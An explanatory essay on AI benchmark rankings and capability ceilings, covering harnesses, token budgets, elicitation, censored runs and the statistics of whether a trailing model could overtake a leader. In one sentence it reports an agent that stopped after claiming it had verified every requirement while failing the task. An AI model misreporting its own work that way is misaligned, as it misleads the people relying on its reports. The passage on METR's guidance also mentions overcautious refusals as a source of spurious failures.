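# Current benchmark rankings and the capability ceilings of AI models

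## What a ceiling is and how a trailing model could have a higher one

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark rankings order AI models by the scores they reach under some limit on time, money or computation. A model's ceiling is the highest score it would reach with more effort, which may mean a longer run, more attempts, better software around the model or further training. The ceiling can vary with the kind of effort, so a claim about it is incomplete without specifying that kind.

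If model B scores below model A at today's limit, it might still match or beat A with more effort. A ranking table doesn't show whether B is less able than A, whether B started slowly and the testers stopped it while its score was still climbing, or whether they ran it in software that suits A better.

### Runs, budgets and performance curves

Most of the tests discussed here involve agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, issuing commands, reading the results and correcting themselves. A run is one attempt by a model at one task, including the full record of that attempt. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, calls the attempt a "trial" and the record a "transcript" or "trajectory". Each run has a budget, which is the most tokens, time, money or attempts it may use. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.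 Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computation a model uses during a run, as opposed to the computation used to train it.

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called its harness or scaffold, supplies tools and instructions, carries out the model's commands, passes errors back and manages what the model can still see of its earlier work. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, as Anthropic stresses. The protocol is the full set of test conditions: harness, budget, feedback, number of submissions and scoring rule. Many of these details are easy to overlook. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in a range of harnesses. One of these, OpenHands, ends a run after 500 steps, while another, PI, has no step limit.

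A model's score at one budget is a single point on its performance curve, which plots score against the budget used. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) prefers to describe a model by the whole curve. If the curve is still rising when testers stop, the score they report is only a lower bound, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), also from AISI, draws such curves from each run's best score and the number of tokens at which the run first reached it. It counts the run as zero before that point and at its best score from then on, then averages over runs. This best-so-far score can rise or stay level but never fall, even if a model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

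### Three senses of "ceiling"

The narrowest sense keeps the protocol as it is and lets only the budget grow. The ceiling is then an asymptote, the value that a fitted curve approaches as the budget grows without limit. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed group, offers a convenient formula. The group gave agents at least twelve hours on each of 134 tasks, averaged their best-so-far scores over the tasks, and fitted the curve

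S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

Here t is the elapsed time, Smax is the asymptote, tmid is the time when the curve reaches half of Smax, and β sets how steeply the curve climbs. The group describes Smax as the attainable score ceiling. Nobody observes it directly, and it is hard to tell whether a partial curve can identify it.

In a second sense, the ceiling is the score at a stated large budget, which requires no extrapolation. McFadyen and colleagues capped runs on their five main benchmarks at 5 to 30 million tokens, one to three orders of magnitude above the usual defaults. They measured the slope of each curve over the last doubling of the budget and treated growth as weak when it fell below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, all six models were still improving faster than that at 10 million tokens, so their scores at that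 budget, though valid, are not asymptotes. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that a cap on the number of turns, or a timeout, can produce an apparent plateau.

In the widest sense, a model's ceiling is the best score it could reach with any harness, prompt or further training. Testing can raise the known minimum for this ceiling but cannot establish a maximum, because somebody may always find a better harness. This is still the sense that matters for many questions of risk. In draft guidelines, METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, aimed to measure a practical version of it, the capabilities that a plausible amount of work on the finished model would make accessible. One of its reasons was that people who steal a model or download its public weights can modify it themselves.

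Two models can rank differently in each sense. A slow model with a high asymptote may be behind at a budget of ten million tokens and ahead at a billion. Changing the harness can also reorder models, even when the nominal time limit stays the same. In Li and colleagues' data on 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands harness and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 31, a lead of 7.94 percentage points for Claude. In the PI harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38, a lead of 30.16 points for GPT. When each model is scored by its best result across the five harnesses it ran in, GPT leads 38 to 36. That two-task gap rests on one counted run per task, so it is weak evidence of which model is better. A tester using only OpenHands or only PI would still have reported a clear winner, but which model won would have depended on the harness.

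Picking the best of several noisy scores also inflates every model's result somewhat. *Harness-Bench* (2026) checked for this with ten models in seven harnesses. It compared choosing one harness for all models with choosing one for each model, and measured the results on tasks not used to make the choice. Choosing one for each model earned full credit more often in all 20 repetitions, so at least some of the fit between a model and a harness carries over to new tasks.

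An ordinary leaderboard of agents is good evidence about which pair of model and harness is ahead, but often poor evidence about which model is. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated a reliability coefficient for a collection of agent benchmarks. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far differences in observed scores reflect differences that would persist under new conditions. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models regardless of harness, depending on the benchmark. With the few harnesses in the data, even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the coefficient for models by at most 0.097.

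### Elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through compute, prompts, harness or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Using more tokens is only one method, though people sometimes use the word as if it meant just that. The methods in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, a scaffold that guides revision, and several copies of a model that criticise one another. According to research that AISI cites, such methods can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

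The methods can give very different results, as they did on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added about 0.3 points. When models could submit again, the share of runs above a pass mark was about 14 points higher for the best submission than for the first. Part of this gain comes from the best-so-far rule, since models on this benchmark often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. Even so, a tester who varied only the token budget would have seen almost no improvement and missed the better answers the models could produce.

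METR's elicitation guidelines judge whether a failure should count against a model by how easily a tester could fix it. A "spurious" failure has an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks, as when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model refuses out of misplaced caution. METR recommends that testers fix the problem and run the task again, or count the run as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Other failures fall in between because fixing them on one task would hurt performance on others. METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not tested whether the categories hold up. The distinction is still useful for ceilings, because a low score caused by spurious failures is almost no evidence about a model's limits.

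### Two curves that cross

Under the EdgeBench formula, a trailing model can have the higher asymptote. For example, two hypothetical models could both have β = 1, with Smax = 60 and tmid = 1 hour for model A, and Smax = 80 and tmid = 4 hours for model B.

| Hours | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| 8 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| 24 | 57.6 | 68.6 |
| no limit | 60 | 80 |

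At one hour A scores 60 / (1 + 1) = 30 and B scores 80 / (1 + 4) = 16, so A has nearly twice B's score. The crossing, the budget at which the trailing model's curve overtakes the leader's, comes where the two formulas are equal:

Setting 60t / (t + 1) = 80t / (t + 4) gives 60t + 240 = 80t + 80, so t = 8 hours.

Early in a run, when t is much smaller than tmid, the score is approximately (Smax/tmid) × t, so A starts by gaining 60 points an hour and B starts by gaining 20. The early order depends on the ratio of Smax to tmid, while the final order depends only on Smax. The curves cross because A has the higher ratio and B has the higher Smax.

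The table also shows the difference between the first two senses of ceiling. A tester who used four hours as the "large" budget, four times the original limit, would still find A ahead by 8 points, though B's asymptote is 20 points higher. The third sense matters if someone builds a harness that wastes less of B's time. If the harness cuts B's tmid from 4 hours to 1 without changing Smax, B scores 40 at one hour and leads from the start.

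These numbers are illustrative, and they are smoother than results on single tasks. In EdgeBench, the formula fits averages over many tasks, while single tasks show long plateaus and sudden jumps. Curves do cross in measured data. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) describes a benchmark's ranking as a set of orderings, one for each token budget.

### Headroom is not a higher ceiling

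Headroom is the distance from a model's present score to 100%. A trailing model always has more headroom than the leader, but its ceiling may or may not be higher. At one hour, A has 70 points of headroom and B has 84. A third model, C, with Smax = 50 and tmid = 2.125 hours, also scores 16 at one hour, so it has the same headroom as B. But C reaches only 39.5 at eight hours and 45.9 at twenty-four, and it never catches A.

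A perfect score may also be impossible for any model, because benchmarks contain faulty tasks. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task every time over many attempts, the task is most likely broken.

McFadyen and colleagues use "headroom" to mean the gain they measured when they raised a benchmark's usual token budget. Unlike the distance to 100%, this gain is evidence about a model's ceiling. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, scores rose by an average of 11.7 points when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens, though the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, scores rose by 0.3 points when the budget went from 16 million to 30 million.

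### Ordinary reasons for trailing

Model B starts more slowly, which may be due to its habits. One of METR's examples is an agent that checks every step carefully and runs out of tokens before it finishes. The tasks may also cause a slower start. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested could complete the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A smaller token budget would have hidden any difference in the models' ability to finish.

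A run that uses up its budget before succeeding is censored, meaning that we don't know how much budget it needed or whether any amount would have been enough. A run can also be cut off well before it uses up its nominal budget. The PI harness ends a run if a turn is cut short by the limit on the length of a single output. openJiuwen, another harness in Li and colleagues' study, asks the model to continue instead. It resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them went on to score above zero.

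Some runs stop before using their full budget, either because the harness ends them or because the model does. OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical errors. It ended 55 runs this way, 48 of them because Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 kept issuing an edit command without its required content. In openJiuwen, Kimi failed 45 of the Terminal-Bench 4 tasks, and in 35 of those failures it stopped after reporting that it had verified every requirement, so a longer time limit would not have helped.

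A poor fit between a model and its harness can look just like a lack of ability. Li and colleagues ran Kimi on the same image-editing task in two harnesses. In both, it issued a command that left the image editor waiting for input forever. PI has no default time limit on commands, so the model received no further output and the run expired at 40 minutes with a score of zero. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then found the cause, checked the output and passed, in 11 minutes total. This was partly luck, because the stuck command had already written the image. The effect also appears in whole-benchmark scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives 45.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code.

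Benchmark scores are also noisy. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a software benchmark and found that a score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration of the computers alone can shift scores by several points, sometimes more than the gap between neighbours on a leaderboard. When one model trails another by a margin this small, the gap may not reflect a difference between the models.

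Finally, the model may be less able. The usual sign is that its score stops rising even when it gets more budget. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports a good example from agents that train other models. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition and the hardest benchmark in the study, about 14 million more tokens led to only one more solved problem, which is within the noise. The paper explains that the task needed a strategy the agent did not start with, and that the extra tokens went into refining the strategy it had. This is decent evidence of a low ceiling in the first sense but weaker evidence of one in the third, because a prompt, a tool or a round of training might supply the missing strategy, and adding tokens does not test that.

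## What theory says a partial curve can reveal

Testers rarely see a whole performance curve. They see the part up to the budget they could afford and have to infer the rest.

### Early scores and the asymptote

In the EdgeBench formula, S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β), the term (tmid/t)^β is much larger than 1 when t is much smaller than tmid. The formula then reduces to

S(t) ≈ Smax × (t/tmid)^β

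On logarithmic axes this is a straight line. Its slope gives β and its height gives the ratio Smax/tmid^β. These two measurements cannot determine all three parameters (Smax, tmid and β), so a model approaching a high ceiling slowly can produce nearly the same early data as one approaching a low ceiling quickly.

Suppose two models have β = 1. The first has Smax = 80 and tmid = 4 hours, and the second has Smax = 40 and tmid = 2 hours. Both initially gain 20 points an hour.

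| Hours | Smax 80, tmid 4 h | Smax 40, tmid 2 h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 16.0 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| 24 | 68.6 | 36.9 |

The curves are less than a point apart at half an hour and almost 32 points apart at 24 hours. The only early sign of the difference is a slight bend in each curve. With β = 1, the score is the straight line divided by 1 + t/tmid, so at a tenth of tmid the bend lowers the score by about 9%. To estimate tmid from the bend, a tester would have to measure scores with an error much smaller than that.

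Collecting more early data helps little. Biochemists know the same curve, with β = 1, as the Michaelis–Menten law, which relates the speed of an enzyme reaction to the concentration of the substance it consumes. Schnell (2026), in *From Signals to Measurands*, simulated two experiments on one such reaction, with a true midpoint of 50 micromolar. In the first, the concentration started at a fifth of the midpoint and fell from there. In the second, it started at four times the midpoint and fell through it. Both fitted curves matched their data well. Over 400 repetitions, the central 95% of midpoint estimates ran from 48.6 to 51.3 in the second experiment, but from about 15 to 10,000, the highest value the search allowed, in the first. Quadrupling the observations in the first experiment still left the midpoint without an upper limit in most repetitions. Repeating a benchmark many times at the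 same small budget should similarly improve the estimate of the early slope but add little information about the asymptote.

All of this assumes that the formula is right. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that three exact measurements determine a logistic curve, the most common S-shape. They also construct a family of S-shaped curves that grow identically until each reaches half of its own asymptote. Even infinitely many exact measurements before that point could not distinguish an asymptote of 1 from one of 5. Fitting a logistic curve to such data would give a definite asymptote, but only because of the choice of curve. Their practical example is the spread of a technology, where the early data come only from enthusiasts, who may behave differently from later buyers. Similarly, early successes on a benchmark may come mostly from easy tasks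 and carry little information about the hard ones.

No general law determines which curve is right. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviewed how the performance of learning algorithms changes with the amount of training data and found no universal shape. In *EdgeBench*, the preferred formula had a typical error of 0.390 points over the full curves, and three other S-shaped formulas had errors between 0.398 and 0.404. The four formulas fit almost equally well but can imply different ceilings.

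The choice of curve can change which of the two leading models appears to have the higher ceiling. Claude Opus 4.8's published scores were 39.0, 45.7 and 49.8 at two, four and eight hours, and GPT-5.5's were 36.8, 42.1 and 46.3. Curves of the EdgeBench form that pass exactly through these points have asymptotes of 54.3 for Claude and 55.8 for GPT. Weibull curves, one of the three alternatives, level off sooner and give 51.7 for Claude and 51.0 for GPT. Both forms predict the measured 12-hour scores to within 0.4 points. An exact fit to three points makes no allowance for noise, so neither pair of asymptotes is a serious estimate. Still, all the points come well after the fitted tmid, where the asymptote should be easiest to estimate. *EdgeBench* cautions that Smax describes the range over which the curve was fitted and may not be an absolute upper bound.

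### When a lead is safe

A tester may be able to rule out a crossing without estimating either asymptote, given a limit on how much the trailing model can still gain. Let A(t) and B(t) be the best-so-far scores of the leader and the trailing model, and let γ be the most that B can gain after budget b. At any later budget t,

B(t) ≤ B(b) + γ and A(t) ≥ A(b).

If A(b) − B(b) > γ, then B(t) < A(b) ≤ A(t), so B never overtakes A.

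Scores can fall if, for example, the tester grades the latest answer instead of the best one. To guarantee that A stays ahead, its lead must then exceed the most that B can gain plus the most that A can lose. Some learners do get worse with more data, as Viering and Loog describe.

This reasoning underlies the guarantee for successive halving, a procedure that drops weak candidates early to save computation. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2016) analysed it as a way to choose settings for training a model in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*. They assume that each candidate's loss (its error, so lower is better) eventually settles at a final value. Each candidate has an envelope γ(t), the smallest non-increasing function that bounds the distance between its current loss and its final one. Once the gap between two candidates' current losses exceeds the sum of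 their envelopes, the candidate with the lower loss will also have the lower final loss.

The procedure gives every candidate an equal share of the budget, discards the worse half and repeats. With eight candidates and 24 hours to divide, each candidate first runs for one hour, the best four run for two more hours and the best two for another four. The winner has run for seven hours by the end, whereas an equal split would have given each candidate three. Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that the procedure returns the best candidate if the budget is large enough for the envelopes to shrink enough relative to the gaps between final values. With a smaller budget, it can discard a slow starter. Model B from the earlier example, with an asymptote of 80, does not pass model A until eight hours, so it would lose to A at seven hours even if both reached the last round.

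But testers don't usually know γ. Knowing that a curve converges doesn't help, because it could converge arbitrarily slowly. Jamieson and Talwalkar conclude that, without a known rate, nobody can verify that a given candidate is the best or rule it out. Successive halving can run without γ, so it may return the right candidate without its user having any way to know that.

The obvious bound comes from the scoring scale: if the maximum score is 100, B can gain at most 100 − B(b). A cannot score above 100 either, so its lead cannot exceed that amount, and this bound never satisfies the strict condition.

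Assuming diminishing returns gives a more useful bound. *Efficient Automatic CASH via Rising Bandits* (2020), a paper on choosing learning algorithms automatically, assumes that each step adds no more than the step before. The future gain is then at most the last increment times the number of steps left, and the procedure drops any candidate whose upper bound is no higher than another's present score. Model C from the earlier example has an asymptote of 50. At four hours it scores 32.7 and is gaining about 2.8 points an hour, while A scores 48. If C's rate cannot rise, it needs at least another 5.4 hours to catch up. This bound settles the ranking of A and C at eight hours but not at 24, because C could eventually reach any score if it kept gaining at a constant rate.

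Bounding the gain over an unlimited budget also requires assuming that the increments shrink quickly enough. *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2023) makes such an assumption. For example, if the increment at step n is at most c/n², the total gain after step b is at most roughly c/b, but calculating this bound still requires a value for c.

Diminishing returns are also a poor assumption for a single agent run, because its score may jump after a long plateau. During the plateau the last increment is zero, so the rule would predict no further gain. Averages over many tasks fit the assumption better, but even the EdgeBench formula has diminishing returns throughout only when β is at most 1.

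Mathematical analysis can supply γ for some simple problems. Jamieson and Talwalkar analyze fitting a linear formula to data, where the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. They stress that some constants are unknown even in such cases, and that tight bounds are very difficult to obtain for other problems. No comparable analysis exists for a language model working on a software task.

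Past experience is probably the most realistic source of a bound. The five models in *EdgeBench* gained between 7.7 and 12.3 points from two to twelve hours. If a tester took 12.3 as γ, Claude Opus 4.8's two-hour lead of 13.0 points over GLM-5.1 would be safe up to twelve hours, but its 2.2-point lead over GPT-5.5 would not. This bound relies on the assumption that the next model will resemble the last five, and it does not extend past the longest time budget in the records.

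### Runs that the budget cuts off

A leaderboard usually counts an unfinished run as a failure, but treating the run as censored is better for studying ceilings. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) do this in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, estimating the probability that an answer to a competition mathematics problem is correct, incorrect or unfinished at each token budget. In one of their examples, a small model tried the same number theory problem three times. One attempt reached the right answer after 1,478 tokens, and the second reached a wrong one after 3,032. The third was still testing possible factors when it hit the cap of 4,096 tokens. The second and third attempts both score zero, but only the second gave a wrong answer.

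The counts that Jiang and colleagues report for each model are enough to calculate worst-case bounds on its score. The score is lowest if every unfinished answer is counted as wrong and highest if every one is counted as right.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Unfinished | Possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B | 13,496 | 330 | 44 | 97.3–97.6% |
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B | 12,711 | 211 | 948 | 91.6–98.5% |
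| Qwen2.5 14B | 10,806 | 3,041 | 23 | 77.9–78.1% |

At the cap, Qwen3.5 trails Gemma by 5.7 points, but its highest possible score is above Gemma's. To overtake Gemma, it would need at least 83% of its unfinished answers to turn out right, and up to 88% if Gemma's unfinished answers were all right too. Of the answers Qwen3.5 finished, 98% were correct. The unfinished ones are probably on harder problems, so that rate may not carry over, but Qwen3.5 could quite plausibly overtake Gemma. Qwen2.5 finished almost all its answers and got many of them wrong, so a higher cap would barely change its score. It could still improve with a better prompt or several attempts.

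Both simple ways to handle the unfinished answers can mislead. Qwen3.5 scores 91.6% if they all count as wrong and 98.4% if they are left out. The second figure covers only the finished answers, and which answers finish depends on the budget.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) uses runs that were cut off to construct bounds on the budget an agent needs for a task, which is the censored quantity. Standard methods assume that the reason a run stopped is unrelated to how it was going. A fixed cap meets this condition, but a harness that ends runs after repeated errors does not, because those runs were probably going badly.

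### Tasks that no budget would solve

Some unfinished runs would have succeeded with more time, and others would have gone on forever. Medical statisticians have a similar problem with patients who have not relapsed when a study ends, since some are cured and others will relapse later. Their cure model carries over directly to tasks that an agent either solves or doesn't:

score(b) = pF(b)

Here p is the share of tasks the model would ever solve under the given protocol, and F(b) is the share of those solvable tasks that need a budget of b or less. As b grows, F(b) approaches 1 and the score approaches its asymptote, p. The tasks the model would never solve correspond to the cured patients. The EdgeBench formula has the same structure, with p = Smax/100 and tmid as the median budget that solvable tasks need.

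Suppose a model has solved 40% of the tasks by the largest budget tested. Then p could be 40%, meaning the model has solved every task it can. But p could also be 80%, with half of the solvable tasks still unsolved, or even 100%. Each of these values can fit the observed curve exactly, because the rest of F lies at budgets nobody has tested.

In the early 1990s, the statisticians Maller and Zhou worked out when the data can determine p. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the height of the final plateau converges on the true share as the sample grows if and only if follow-up can last as long as the slowest case that will eventually have the event. For a benchmark, this means the largest budget must cover the slowest solvable task. Adding tasks or repeating runs cannot make up for a budget that is too small.

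In practice a curve may get close enough to its asymptote much sooner. In *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026) calculate how long a study must last for its curve to come within a chosen distance of the asymptote. By the same calculation, the earlier models A and B, with asymptotes of 60 and 80, come within one point of them after 59 and 316 hours respectively. Comparing the two after equal time therefore favors A, which at 24 hours has reached 96% of its asymptote, while B has reached 86%.

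These times depend heavily on how rare the very slow tasks are. If B's solvable tasks had the same median of four hours but their budgets followed an exponential distribution, which has far fewer extreme values, B would come within a point of its asymptote after about 25 hours. Silva-Resende and colleagues extrapolate from a fitted curve, so their method has to assume the shape of the distribution's tail. *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* (2018) offers an alternative that corrects the estimate when follow-up is too short. It uses the statistics of extreme values, which also require assumptions about the tail.

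If some solvable tasks need very large budgets, the curve can flatten long before it reaches p, so a visible plateau may not mark the ceiling. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging by eye may overstate the cured share, which for a benchmark means understating the ceiling. Maller and Zhou's test treats a long gap between the last observed event and the end of follow-up as evidence that follow-up was sufficient. According to Mudunkotuwa and colleagues, one version of the test too often classifies follow-up as sufficient when it was too short.

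Fitted cure models can also be wrong in either direction. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a comparison of six cancer trials, each analysed at an earlier and a later date. The earlier estimates of mean survival could differ meaningfully from the later ones, in unpredictable directions. A raw score is easier to interpret because, apart from sampling noise, it cannot exceed p, so a short budget can only make it too low.

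### From a score gap to a probability

If the curves cannot settle which ceiling is higher, the most that theory can offer is a probability, and that requires an assumption about how scores and ceilings go together. A simple one is that, across pairs of models, the difference in score and the difference in ceiling are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and that before seeing any scores the tester has no reason to favour either model. If B then trails by d standard deviations of the score difference, its expected ceiling difference is −ρd in standard units, with a variance of 1 − ρ². The probability that B has the higher ceiling is

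P = Φ(−ρd / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| B trails by | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 standard deviations | 44% | 37% | 22% |
| 1 standard deviation | 28% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 2 standard deviations | 12% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody observes asymptotes and so nobody can measure ρ for them directly. In the table, a small gap is very weak evidence of which model has the higher asymptote unless ρ is very high, and neighbours on a leaderboard usually have small gaps.

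The earlier curves suggest that ρ depends on how Smax and tmid vary across models. With β = 1, the early score is proportional to Smax/tmid. If the logarithms of Smax and tmid vary independently, ρ (for log scores and log ceilings) is 0.8 when log tmid varies three quarters as much as log Smax, and 0.5 when it varies about 1.7 times as much. But independence is doubtful. If better models are also faster, ρ is higher. It is lower if models with high ceilings tend to be slow, perhaps because they check their work. If this trade-off is strong enough, ρ is negative, and a lower early score is a sign of a higher ceiling.

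Some evidence suggests that early scores are informative. For the five models in *EdgeBench*, the correlation between scores at two and twelve hours is 0.99, and their order is the same at both times. However, the models span 16 points at two hours, which makes their later order easier to predict, and twelve hours is not the asymptote. *Learning to Rank Learning Curves* (Wistuba and Pedapati, 2020) found that ranking partly trained neural networks by their latest score worked better than some more elaborate forecasting methods. This also supports using early scores, but it concerns the end of a planned training run, not an unlimited one.

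The normal assumption is least reliable for large gaps, because a bug or an unsuitable harness causes some of them. Suppose this makes scores unrelated to ceilings in one pair in ten, and ρ is 0.8 for the rest. The overall correlation is then 0.72, and the normal formula gives a model that trails by two standard deviations a 1.9% chance of having the higher ceiling. The correct figure for this mixture is 5.3%. When a capable model does far worse than expected, it is therefore worth reading the records of its runs before drawing conclusions about its ceiling.

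### Sampling noise

The score gap is uncertain because a benchmark is only a sample of possible tasks. With 100 tasks and an accuracy of 50%, each model's score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. If the two results are unpaired, for example because the models attempted different samples of tasks, the gap between them has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so a lead of 5 points could easily arise by chance.

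Giving both models the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise, because the tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out. If two equally accurate models differ on 20 of 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap is about 4.5 points. Even so, distinguishing a two-point gap from zero at the usual 95% level would take around 1,900 tasks, or around 4,800 if the results were unpaired.

Noise also weakens the link between scores and ceilings. Suppose true score gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.8 with ceiling gaps. If scores were exact, a model trailing by 10 points would have a 9% probability of having the higher ceiling. With the unpaired 100-task benchmark, that probability rises to 24%, because part of the measured 10-point deficit is probably noise.

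Differences between harnesses can have a larger effect than task sampling. When Hardy and colleagues estimated reliability for models regardless of harness, their lowest estimate was 0.148. The usual correction multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability, which would reduce a ρ of 0.8 to 0.31. A model that trailed by one standard deviation of the observed gaps would then have a 37% chance of having the higher ceiling.

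## Controlled tests at several compute budgets

A direct way to test whether a trailing model would catch up is to give several models the same tasks in the same harness and vary only the budget. McFadyen and colleagues did this with 12 models and seven benchmarks, though not every model took every benchmark. In the core of the study, they ran three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six models took the same five benchmarks under two feedback conditions, with five runs per task in each condition. For two cybersecurity benchmarks, the researchers reused earlier AISI data, which covered ten models with a cap of 50 million tokens on one benchmark and five models with a cap of 100 million on the other.

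All models in the grid ran in the same simple harness. When a run's text passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the older part with a summary written by the model, so a run could continue far beyond what the model can read at once. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and the run ended at the first right one. In the other, the model received the same neutral acknowledgment after every answer, and the run continued. If a separate model judged three or more consecutive submissions to be equivalent, the harness ended the run as stuck.

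### Gains beyond the usual budget

McFadyen and colleagues compared each model's score at the cap with its score at the budget published evaluations normally allow. They had to estimate some of these budgets, because 42 of the 61 published sources they checked gave no token limit. The table shows the average gains in points. The last column divides the overall gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

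| Benchmark | Usual budget and cap (tokens) | Gain | Gain with feedback | Gain without | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 15.5 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

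Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines. Gains on it and on FrontierMath varied widely between models. The spread was 10.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 11.0 on FrontierMath, almost as large as the average gains. The FrontierMath figure is also based on only 12 problems.

McFadyen and colleagues group TerminalBench with SWE-Bench Pro as having little headroom. I would interpret the two benchmarks' results differently, because TerminalBench's budget rose by only 37%, and its score grew almost as much per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath's. The starting budget of 7.3 million tokens was also generous, since it corresponds to the longest of TerminalBench's per-task time limits, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes.

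AISI's blog post summarising this work, *More compute, more capability*, gives much larger figures. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, and raising it from 1 million to 5 million improved performance on academic tasks by about 22%. Most of the discrepancy arises because the blog post counts from 1 million tokens, which includes the steep part of the TerminalBench curve, while the study's comparison starts after it, at 7.3 million.

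The blog's percentages are also probably relative increases, not percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. A best-so-far curve never falls, so the gain between 1 million and 5 million tokens cannot be 22 points if both figures describe the same runs. The numbers fit if they are relative increases. On FrontierMath, the six models averaged 62.5% at the cap, up 11.7 points from 1 million tokens, which is a relative increase of 23%. On TerminalBench they averaged 65.7% at the cap, and a relative increase of 25% would mean a gain of about 13 points since 1 million tokens, with only the last 1.3 coming after 7.3 million.

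### The slope at the cap

McFadyen and colleagues judged whether a curve had flattened by its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2)

Here y is the score in percentage points. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is log10(2), or about 0.301, of a tenfold increase, so dividing the gain over the last doubling by log10(2) gives the gain in points per tenfold increase. Their threshold for weak growth, one point per tenfold increase, is about 0.3 points over the last doubling.

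Slopes can indicate that one model will overtake another when the scores alone do not. Models A and B from the earlier example have asymptotes of 60 and 80. With a cap of four hours, A still leads by 48 to 40, but B is closing the gap because its slope is 44.3 and A's is 26.6. With a cap of one hour, the slopes don't indicate that B will overtake A, because B has barely begun to climb and its slope is only 23.6, compared with 33.2 for A. B's slope is also hard to distinguish from the 21.5 of model C, whose asymptote is only 50.

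A shallow slope can likewise mean that a model is already near the maximum score or that it has made little progress. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, the oldest of the five models levelled off after little progress, while the newest levelled off near the top.

The threshold is also very sensitive to individual runs. SWE-Bench Pro had 500 runs per condition (100 tasks, five runs each), so one extra success during the last doubling adds 0.2 points to the score and 0.7 to the slope. Two such successes are enough to move a model from "weak growth" to "still growing". On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per condition, a single late success adds 5.5 to the slope. This sensitivity may explain the inconsistent pattern on SWE-Bench Pro, where Opus 4.5 was above the threshold only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it. The label is more reliable when it is the same for every model.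 All six models were still improving at the cap on TerminalBench, as were all ten on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, which require breaking into a system to find a hidden string. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual budget.

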